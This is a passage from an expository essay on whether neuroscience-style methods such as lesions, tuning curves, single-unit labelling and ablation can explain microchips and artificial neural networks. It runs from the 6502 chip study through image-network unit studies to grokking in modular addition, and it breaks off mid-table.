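Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring. Their earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), described an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their location and connections, and tested it on the part of the chip that holds three registers. One of the types it found consisted of transistors that store a bit in time with the clock. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse. Another controlled when the registers could exchange data with the rest of the chip. Computer architects would recognize these groups, but only because they already know what a register is. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "cell types" differed only in their place in the circuit. The wiring diagram was also necessary for simulating the chip.

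For the lesions, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. Damage to 1,565 transistors had no effect, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

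To plot tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the pixel that the chip had most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some had a single smooth peak, like orientation-tuned cells in the visual cortex. But Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they showed was directly related to pixel brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the chip's activity and the image on the screen change with the stage of the game.

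They next looked at how 64 transistors switched together. Most pairs were only very weakly correlated, which might suggest treating the transistors as independent. But that assumption badly mispredicted how often many of them switched at once. Weak correlations can have this effect because there are so many pairs. If N units each have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is

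N · v · (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

With 64 units and a pairwise correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the summed activity is more than four times what independent units would give. Physiologists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in nervous systems and hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. But a chip made of simple switches also produces this combination, so they can learn little about the interactions from it alone.

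Averaging transistor switching over patches of the chip produced signals that looked much like brain recordings, including rhythms that differed between regions. Jonas and Kording applied Granger causality to these averages. One signal Granger-causes a second if the pasts of both signals together predict the second's future better than the second's past alone. The method correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the instruction decoder influences the status bits. But for Donkey Kong it also detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone who did not already know how the chip worked could not have told the correct results from the mistakes.

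The last method approximated the activity of all the transistors at once as a mixture of six non-negative time courses. Two of these closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These signals are real and important to the chip's operation, but Jonas and Kording identified them by comparing the six time courses with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. They had also chosen the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Knowing that the chip has a clock also does little to explain how it adds numbers.

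### The Donkey Kong transistor

The lesions that stopped only one game are the easiest to misread, because the transistors they disabled implement simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. A physiologist who found that damaging one cell abolished one behaviour but not two others might well conclude that the cell is specialized for that behaviour. The same reasoning would imply that the chip has transistors specialized for Donkey Kong, which is why Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading".

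An invented example shows how the mistake could arise. Suppose a damaged transistor makes an adder lose the digit carried out of the fourth binary place. The chip still gets 3 + 4 right, because 0011 plus 0100 is 0111, with no carry out of the fourth place. But 9 + 8 comes out as 1 instead of 17, because 1001 plus 1000 is 10001 and the adder loses the first digit. If only Donkey Kong needs such a sum before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails. The transistor is necessary for that game and not for the other two, but its role is to carry a digit, so a fourth game might need the same sum and fail too.

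A transistor stuck on can send false signals as well as fail to send true ones, so a game may crash because the damaged transistor disrupts its neighbours. A game may also draw its first frame and go wrong a minute later, so some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to have no effect probably matter.

### Objections and replies

According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, when Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some in the audience said they had had the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man.

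One complaint is that the study did not isolate behaviours. Starting up a game uses almost every part of a processor, whereas physiologists try to design tasks that engage one process at a time. Jonas and Kording agreed that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step. They answered, correctly, that even simple animal tasks involve attention, perception and movement at once, but a monkey reaching for a button is still a narrower test than a whole video game. They also measured tuning less carefully than the best animal studies have. Lettvin and colleagues varied one property of a stimulus at a time to find which one a frog's cell responded to, but Jonas and Kording only correlated transistor activity with whatever the games displayed.

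Another complaint is that Jonas and Kording applied the methods without any hypothesis about the chip. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure does not mean that a whole field, working for decades with specialized tools and theories, would fail too. He compared the study to astronomy before Newton, when astronomers had plenty of data on the planets but could not explain why they moved as they did. Jonas and Kording largely accept the complaint. They write that if they had known the chip contains adders, they could have searched for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a preprint that applies the study's lesson to AI systems, likewise concludes that a theory of function was missing. The complaint is fair, but it supports Marr's advice to start with the task a system performs.

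The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected to comparing the chip to a brain. A small team designed the 6502, while brains evolved over millions of years and have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Any number of programs can run on the same chip, but in the brain "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections. Sejnowski suggested to Live Science that someone try the reverse experiment and study a brain with a logic analyzer, an instrument that works very well on microchips. He said the experiment would fail completely because the brain is not a digital chip.

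Jonas and Kording replied that brains, like chips, have modules, rhythms and signals that switch other parts on and off, and that they saw little reason to expect their methods to give more meaningful results on a brain. This goes a little too far, because a method may fail on a chip simply because its assumptions fit brains better. But the chip does show that some inferences are invalid in general. A transistor can be strongly tuned to brightness without having anything to do with brightness, so a neuron's tuning cannot by itself establish its role.

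Evidence from networks that nobody designed by hand also weakens Sejnowski's objection. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small network that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Silencing one unit at a time suggested that the unit labelled 0 hardly mattered, yet cutting the connection from unit 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Apparently, unit 0 disrupts the network if it stays active without this connection, so losing the connection is worse than losing the whole unit.

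Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore removed units in many combinations and calculated each unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. It is the average amount a unit raises the score when it joins, taken over every possible order of adding the units. Suppose either of two units alone is enough for a score of 100. Removing one at a time leaves the score at 100, so both look useless. But whichever unit joins first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 50. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from a sample of 1,000 orders and found that unit 0 was the most influential in the network. Single lesions can therefore mislead even in an evolved network that does only one thing. The Shapley value corrects the estimate of how much a unit contributes, but doesn't show what the unit does.

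Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, answered the study with a stricter version of Lazebnik's standard. On their definition, someone has reverse-engineered a circuit if she can give a short description of it that yields the smallest set of changes needed to produce some desired behaviour. The description has to be short so that she cannot just store a copy of the whole circuit and try every possible change. They proved that no general procedure can do this for every circuit, even with complete access to it. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The result leaves open the possibility of reverse-engineering individual circuits, and Gurushankar and Grover did so for several simple ones. Their definition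 is a standard for control, so someone could meet it by knowing how to repair a circuit without knowing why anyone would want what it computes.

### Does the brain change cell by cell?

Dechter also doubted the comparison, because learning may change a brain neuron by neuron, while people rewrite whole programs. If the brain's small changes make sense in terms of what an animal thinks or does, then something as small as a neuron must carry meaning. In a computer, nothing smaller than the pieces people change needs to carry meaning of its own.

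The argument would explain why physiologists had been lucky, but small changes can also have effects that make sense in a computer. If a game stores the player's number of lives in binary, a programmer can turn three lives into seven by flipping one bit, from 011 to 111. The effect of that change is easy to describe, but watching bits flip is still a poor way to learn how the game works.

Trained networks are a better test of whether local change produces local meaning. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes every weight (the strength of a connection) after each example or batch of examples:

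new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, which measures the network's error, ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss rises as this one weight increases, and η sets the step size. Each weight has its own derivative and changes by its own amount, which is even more fine-grained than changing neuron by neuron. But all the weights change together, and each derivative depends on the current values of the other weights.

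A network with two weights, a and b, outputs a + b, and the target is 10. The loss is half the squared error, so its derivative with respect to each weight is a + b − 10. If a starts at 1 and b at 3, the error is −6. With a learning rate η of 0.25, both weights rise by 1.5 in the first step and by 0.75 in the second, and they settle at 4 and 6. If they start at 5 and −1 instead, they settle at 8 and 2. Both networks learn the same thing because the task fixes only the sum of the weights. The starting point determines the difference between them, so the final value of a single weight has no meaning on its own.

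Dechter's conclusion therefore does not follow from local change alone. It also requires that each piece of learning affect only a few neurons and leave the rest nearly unchanged. Learning may work roughly this way among the concept cells of the medial temporal lobe, but it did not in Robinson's eye-movement networks.

A more important difference, as Sejnowski's point about software shows, is that learning changes a brain's connections, while running Donkey Kong does not change the chip's transistors. The transistors have to serve every program, so one should not expect any of them to be specialized for a game. A neuron could become specialized for something the animal has learned, but researchers still have to find out in each case whether it has.

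### Explaining a network by how it learned

If a single weight means so little, one could explain the training instead. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers understand the code and can teach it to students, so Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining networks by their architecture (how the units are arranged and connected), their objective (the loss that training reduces) and their learning rule. They think neuroscientists should likewise study how the brain learns to work rather than how it works.

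Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far a description can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. In 2019, networks that classify everyday photographs could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the compressed versions. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the many arbitrary facts about the world. A person knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no short formula implies such things. Physicists can summarize a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

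In the two-weight network, the objective explains why the weights add up to 10, and the learning rule explains why the difference between them stays the same during training. Inspecting the finished weights would not reveal either reason. The objective is close to what Marr wanted at the computational level, but his three levels have no obvious place for a learning rule.

But the recipe for training a network does not explain the trained network. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, had already noted that researchers know an artificial network's connections, the activity of every unit, its learning rule and everything it saw in training, and still have to ask what it would mean to understand it. In the models of the fly's eye, networks with the same wiring, task and learning rule arrived at different solutions, so the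 recipe cannot explain which solution a particular network found. Nor can it explain why a network that usually recognizes cats mistakes a particular cat for a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording accepted that researchers might one day understand trained networks, but wrote that nobody familiar with the methods of the time would claim to understand a model such as GPT-2 well. Methods have since improved, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes mechanistic interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework.

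### Tests with known answers

Jonas and Kording's more lasting proposal was to check methods on systems that people already understand. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, did this on the 6502 for methods that infer causes from recordings. They disturbed one transistor at a time and noted which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were linked. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to recognize linked pairs from undisturbed activity. The training examples came from one half of the chip's transistors and the test examples from the other. The transformer did significantly better than Granger causality and other standard methods.

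The recordings therefore contained more information about causes than the standard methods could extract. But the transformer needed many examples from the same chip with known causal effects. To use this approach on a brain, experimenters would first have to disturb enough neurons to supply those examples. The resulting map of influences would still not show what the circuit computes.

*Tracr* (2023) provides solved examples for research on artificial networks by introducing a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. For example, if the program calculates what share of the letters so far are x, the compiler determines where the network marks each x and where it calculates the share. A researcher can then apply an interpretability method to the weights and count how many of these parts it finds and how many nonexistent parts it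 reports. Such networks could become benchmarks for comparing methods. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) addresses the reverse task of recovering a program from a compiled transformer.

Compiled networks are much simpler than trained ones, and *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to ever compile a full language model this way. Compiled networks also lack the arbitrary details that training leaves behind, such as the difference between the two weights above. A method could therefore succeed on them because they are unusually tidy.

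Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, describes a more general problem with testing methods on systems whose answers are known. Researchers who know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge guided them there. Tests that people build by hand also favour methods that find the kind of simple mechanism people already expect. She recommends testing the tools on trained networks, which nobody fully understands but which researchers can record and alter completely. A method passes if its explanation correctly predicts the results of new experiments on the network. This test is harder, and a method can pass it by finding a mechanism that nobody had thought of. Compiled networks are still useful for catching bad methods, since a method that cannot recover a program of a few lines is unlikely to do better on a network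 that learned from millions of examples.

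## Single units in image-recognition networks

Image-recognition networks suit Lindsay's kind of test, because nobody decides in advance what their units will respond to.

### What a unit computes and how researchers label it

An artificial unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + b)

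In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each unit applies the same weights at every position, producing a map of its responses. The simple on-centre cell from the row of six intensities is one such unit, with weights of −½, 1 and −½ and no bias. It outputs 5 on the bright side of the edge and 0 elsewhere, because the cut-off turns the −5 on the dark side into 0. Units in later layers take these maps as inputs and can respond to more complicated patterns over larger areas. Training adjusts the weights only to make the network name more images correctly.

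The simplest way to label a unit is to collect the images that excite it most and look for what they share. This can mislead. Many of the images that most excite one unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, show clocks, but other tests suggest that the unit responds to curves. Researchers therefore also synthesize images, using a program that starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activity. The resulting image shows what drives the unit and not just what tends to accompany it, but only at the top of the unit's range of activity.

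Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They assembled pictures in which people had marked almost 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they found the level that its activity exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with the regions for each concept, over the whole collection, using a score called intersection over union:

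IoU = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one of them

If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000 and the two share 300, its score for lamps is 300/2,700, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if it scored above 0.04 for any concept, and named it after the concept with the highest score. This threshold is low, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each exceed it if they share only 77. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors, but not which networks had more of them. The method can't find a concept that nobody has labeled, and it gives only one name to a unit that scores above the threshold for several.

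In AlexNet, a widely studied network from 2012, units for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more units for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth. To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images for each unit, with the patches that most excited it highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. For 194 of the 256 units in the fifth layer, raters agreed with descriptions that people had written earlier. For these units, a second group accepted the human descriptions 91 percent of the time, and raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels. In the first layer the figures were 82 and 37 percent. The automatic labels did worse there partly because the collection had few names for simple patterns.

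This test covers only a unit's strongest responses. Someone can agree that the patches that activate a unit most strongly show lamps without being able to predict its response to a new picture, so the test is weak evidence even for the first of the three claims people can make by calling a unit "interpretable". Raters accepted no description for about a quarter of the units in the fifth layer.

### Ten curve detectors

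In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten units in one layer of InceptionV1 far more thoroughly. They grasped the basics at first glance and expected the study to take a week, but it took months. They chose curves because most researchers already accepted that networks learn to detect edges, and because curves are easy to draw. Physiologists had also found neurons tuned to curvature in V4, an area of the monkey's visual cortex, so they could copy those experiments.

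Each unit responded most to curves of one orientation. The images the researchers synthesized for these units always contained curves, even when the researchers set the program to favour variety. For one of the units, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the unit's responses. He had labelled nearly all the photographs that strongly excited the unit as curves.

However, the unit is inactive in 89 percent of cases and usually responds weakly in the rest. When the researchers weighted the cases by response strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the unit's total activity. They attributed much of the remainder to labelling errors. Cammarata had started seeing afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and maps of what had driven the unit often showed faint curves that he had missed. This explanation is plausible, but the maps come from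 the same network, so they are not an independent check on what the photographs contain.

Drawn curves gave cleaner evidence because the researchers could vary one property at a time, much as Lettvin's group had done with the frog. The best curves raised a unit's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the units responded to curves with a wide range of radii. Angles excited them less than curves, and the response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. As the researchers rotated a curve, one unit's response faded while the next one's rose. However, barely visible changes in a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations, a weakness that a smooth tuning curve would hide.

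The ten units covered most orientations but left some gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports additional curve detectors that fill the gaps, found using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active features from a large learned set. Even in this easily interpreted family, nobody could have found these features by examining one unit at a time, because they are directions, or weighted combinations of units.

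The researchers also studied how the network builds its curve detectors. *Zoom In* (2020), which introduced the series of articles on these units, claims that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this by working out how earlier units for lines and edges combine into curve detectors, then building a small network from scratch using the same core ideas. Its units responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations much as the learned units did, although this does not guarantee a match on photographs. Inspecting the learned units and their connections did lead to a program, unlike the discovery of hand-detecting cells that Marr complained about.

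Curve detectors also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel. This might help the network recognize wheels, clock faces or fur, or it might be a by-product of a convenient way to wire a curve detector. The researchers had every weight and still could not choose between these explanations. Marr thought that studying the hardware could not answer this kind of question. A unit in the next layer seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other orientations for no obvious reason. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. The researchers took this as an example of how subjective a label can be.

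### Are selective units important?

Two years before the work on curves, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had questioned whether networks depend on the units that are easiest to label. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's average activity for its best class and m₂ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

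They then held one unit at a time at zero and measured how much the network's error rose. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the damage hardly depended on the unit's selectivity (a correlation of 0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing more selective units did less damage (−0.428). Early layers produced most of that correlation, and later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the same photographs. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. The researchers concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might be misleading.

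The study measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as curves. A curve detector responds to clocks, cups and wheels, so it may score low on class selectivity even if it detects curves reliably. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not apply to selectivity for features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that average accuracy hides most of the damage from removing a unit. They studied a version of AlexNet that recognizes 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded most to pictures of beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so a small drop in overall accuracy is compatible with a large drop in a particular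 class.

When Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responded to waterfalls, the network's accuracy on the waterfall class fell by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-affected class. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing units at random had a negligible effect.

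Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will usually do worse by chance. But chance cannot explain the largest effects. Each class had 200 test images, so a fall of 23 points means 46 more errors, and youth hostels and bedrooms are the classes one would expect to suffer. The unit's label, "bed", therefore has better support than "Donkey Kong transistor" had. Jonas and Kording's only reason to connect a transistor with a game was the effect of their lesions, whereas "bed" came from the unit's responses and correctly predicted which classes its removal would harm.

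### Training selectivity up or down

Ablation has another limitation. The rest of the network learned its weights with the unit in place, so removing it does not show whether the network had to learn such a unit at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity of the units)

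A negative α discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. The main experiment used ResNet18, an 18-layer network, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (α = 0) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| Selectivity discouraged (α = −1) | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| Selectivity discouraged more (α = −3) | 0.12 | No significant difference from ordinary training |
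| Selectivity encouraged (α = 5) | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5, and about two percentage points when it was reduced by a factor of 20. A third network, similar to the older VGG16 design, lost about one point when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of 10. Leavitt and Morcos did not reduce selectivity in the output layer, because its units have to be selective for classes.

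A network could satisfy the new term by moving selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the pressure increased, so the networks had lost some selectivity rather than just moving it. But in the last two convolutional layers, the most selective combinations stayed about as selective as before. These layers may have kept much of the information about classes but stopped aligning it with single units.

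In a blog post on the experiments, Meta AI (2020) asked whether selective units help a network function or are only a by-product. Meta AI reported that less selective networks coped better with blurred and noisy images but were easier to fool with deliberately altered ones. It argued that if a network can recognize cats without cat units, researchers should not try to understand networks by focusing on such units.

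This conclusion is too strong. Leavitt and Morcos's experiments show that networks can do without selective units, but a network that has learned them may still use them, as the bed unit shows in the trained network that Zhou and colleagues studied. Similarly, Marr's cash register could add in binary, but understanding a decimal register still requires looking at how it handles decimal digits. Leavitt and Morcos also pointed out that their experiments covered only convolutional networks that classify images.

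### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blamed much of the confusion on claims that no experiment could contradict. They showed how to improve one such claim in stages:

1. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
2. If feature selectivity matters, networks should contain selective units. This can be false, but finding such units says little about whether the network needs them.
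3. If the network needs selective units to reach its best accuracy, removing them should lower accuracy. This at least concerns cause and effect.
4. If the network needs units that are selective for curves, removing them should lower accuracy on round objects, and more so for the more selective units. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing single units.

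The last version is the most useful because it tests two competing explanations and specifies which images the network should classify less accurately. Zhou and colleagues' results meet part of this standard, since removing a unit lowered accuracy on the expected classes, and removing more selective units lowered it further. The curve studies met a different standard by predicting responses and rebuilding the mechanism.

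Leavitt and Morcos also warned that attractive pictures can mislead, using an example from Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a unit responds to random static. The most likely value for each pixel is the average, so a program that searches for the unit's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that excites the unit. Leavitt and Morcos wanted controlled experiments on whether explanations help people. One such experiment found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly determined a network's answer, did not help people predict the network's answers. Another found that the maps helped only slightly.

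### Rotating a layer

There is also a mathematical reason why units need not mean anything. Take a linear network, in which units may be negative and nothing cuts them off at zero. A layer's activity is a list of numbers h, and the next layer computes Vh, where V is a table of weights. A rotation Q replaces each unit's activity with a mixture of several units' activities. Because Qᵀ reverses the rotation, using the weights VQᵀ afterwards gives

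(VQᵀ)(Qh) = Vh

Rotating the units' values and adjusting the output weights to match leaves the output the same for every input. Suppose one unit encodes brightness and has the value 3, another encodes redness and has the value 1, and the output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Rotating these values by 45 degrees gives (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83 and (1 − 3)/√2 = −1.41. With new weights of 2.12 and −0.71, the output is still 7, but each unit now mixes brightness with redness. If training depends only on the output, it does not favor the readable network over the mixed one.

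Bau and colleagues used this fact to test whether the units of real networks are more interpretable than random combinations of units. Some earlier researchers had reported that they are not. If that were right, rotating a layer should produce different detectors but about as many of them. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activity of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation destroyed no information, because reversing it before the next layer would leave the network's output unchanged.

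*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, also concludes that units are much more interpretable than one would expect of arbitrary directions. Training must therefore favour the units' own axes for some reason other than the layer's ability to tell inputs apart. The rotation test does not show what that reason is.

### The energy argument

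Whittington and Dorrell find that some axes can require less energy than others because firing uses energy and firing rates cannot be negative.

Suppose two units have to encode two independent variables, x and y, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. If each unit encodes one variable, it needs a baseline of 1 to stay above zero:

x + 1 and y + 1

If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the units encode the sum and the difference of the variables, divided by √2. The smallest value of (x + y)/√2 is −2/√2, or −1.41, and the same is true of the difference. Each unit therefore needs a baseline of 1.41:

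(x + y)/√2 + 1.41 and (y − x)/√2 + 1.41

Both codes carry the same information and vary by the same amount, but the rotated one requires 41 percent more activity on average. For a rotation by angle θ, the baseline is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is smallest when each unit encodes one variable.

Limiting energy use would not always be enough on its own. If energy use is the sum of the squared activities and activities can be negative, rotation makes no difference. The total is 3² + 1² = 10 for the brightness and redness units above and 2.83² + 1.41² = 10 for the rotated pair. If activity can't fall below zero, the rotated units need a larger baseline, which raises the average squared activity of each unit in the x and y example from 1.33 to 2.33.

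The result also depends on how the variables occur together. Suppose |x| + |y| is at most 1, so that x and y never reach their extremes at the same time.

| Possible values of x and y | Baseline per unit, one variable each | Baseline per unit, rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination from −1 to 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Only combinations with \|x\| + \|y\| at most 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

Each variable can still reach −1 on its own, so separate units need the same baseline as before. But x + y never falls below −1, so the rotated units need a baseline of only 1/√2, or about 0.71, and mixing is now more efficient. On a graph, the possible values fill a square in the first case and a diamond in the second. Whittington and Dorrell write that single-variable units emerge only if the inputs have enough "square-ness", and they use this condition to explain why the firing patterns of grid cells sometimes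 warp towards rewards. An investigator therefore needs to know which combinations of inputs occur to tell whether a mixed unit is an accident of learning or the most efficient code.

Many artificial networks meet the same conditions. Their units output zero instead of negative values, and training often penalizes large weights. Whittington and Dorrell cite evidence that such units become more specialized and more like neurons in the brain. This could explain why rotation removed so many of AlexNet's detectors, although Bau and colleagues did not test that explanation. The argument also depends on having enough units for all the variables, but in superposition a network stores more features than it has units.

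### Reading an algorithm from its units

Costs can also decide which algorithm a network learns, as in Whittington and Dorrell's altered XOR task, where single units reveal the solution. The four inputs are

- (1, 1, Δ) and (−1, −1, Δ), for which the network should output 1
- (1, −1, −Δ) and (−1, 1, −Δ), for which it should output −1

Δ is the margin by which the third number determines the answer. The solution that uses only this number needs two units, one for each sign, because a unit's output cannot be negative. The other solution has four units, one for each input.

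Whittington and Dorrell calculated how large the weights have to be in each case. In the two-unit solution, let α be the size of the weight into each unit and β the size of the weight out of it. The output has the right size if αβΔ = 1. Under this condition, the sum of the squared weights, 2(α² + β²), has a minimum of 4/Δ, reached when α and β are equal. In the four-unit solution, each unit's weights point towards its own input, whose length is √(2 + Δ²), and the same reasoning gives a minimum of 8/√(2 + Δ²).

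| Δ | Cost with two units | Cost with four units | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 5.33 | Four units |
| 0.82 | 4.90 | 4.90 | Equal |
| 1 | 4 | 4.62 | Two units |

The penalties on the weights are equal when Δ is √(2/3), or about 0.82. A small weight penalty therefore favours four units when Δ is smaller than this and two units when it is larger.

Jarvis and colleagues, who devised the task, had already derived the same value of Δ from learning speed. They calculated how fast a network learns each solution and found that one is faster below exactly this value and the other above it. Tuning can therefore show which solution a network has learned without showing whether cost or speed favoured it. A plot of the whole population's activity would also tell the two networks apart, because the two-unit network has only two patterns of activity for the four inputs, while the four-unit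 network has four.

Whittington and Dorrell accept that researchers can often succeed without looking at single neurons, and argue only that there is no reason to ignore useful evidence. They expect exceptions, such as neurons that compute with the timing of spikes as well as their rate. They also call their broader thesis, that a few biological details largely determine the brain's algorithms, "a long way from substantiated". To prove it, researchers would have to know what a brain area computes and then work out its algorithm independently. Most of their examples come from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. In vision, they write, researchers do not know the algorithm and often do not know the task either. Researchers do know the task of an image-recognition network, because they chose it, but they have no independent description of its algorithm to compare with what they read from its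 units.

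## Networks trained to add

Like Marr's cash register, a small network trained to add could do so in many ways, but it learns its method from examples. Unlike image recognition, addition has a complete definition and several known methods, and researchers can test the network on every possible input.

Most of this research uses modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, the modulus is 12, so 8 + 6 is 2.

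### A network that learned late

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds with a modulus of 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The numbers arrive as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. For each symbol, the network looks up a learned list of 128 values, called an embedding. Four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, combine information about the two numbers at the equals sign. A layer of 512 units then processes the result, and further weights turn the units' activity into scores.

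Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on new pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. In these experiments, grokking occurred only if training penalized large weights or restrained the network in some similar way.

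### Adding angles

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The angles add up to 450 degrees, and subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

The embedding stores each angle θ as two values, cos θ and sin θ, so the network can't simply add the angles. It needs two formulas from trigonometry:

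cos(θ₁ + θ₂) = cos θ₁ · cos θ₂ − sin θ₁ · sin θ₂

sin(θ₁ + θ₂) = sin θ₁ · cos θ₂ + cos θ₁ · sin θ₂

For 7, the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is −0.5. For 8, they are −0.5 and −0.87. The formulas give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is the point at 90 degrees.

Each possible answer then scores the cosine of its angular distance from this point. The correct hour scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, and with a modulus of 113 the neighbours would score 0.998. To separate the answers better, the network uses several circles with different frequencies. At frequency 5, for example, each hour is a step of 5 × 30 = 150 degrees around the circle. Adding the scores from frequencies 1 and 5 gives the following totals for 7 + 8.

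| Possible answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
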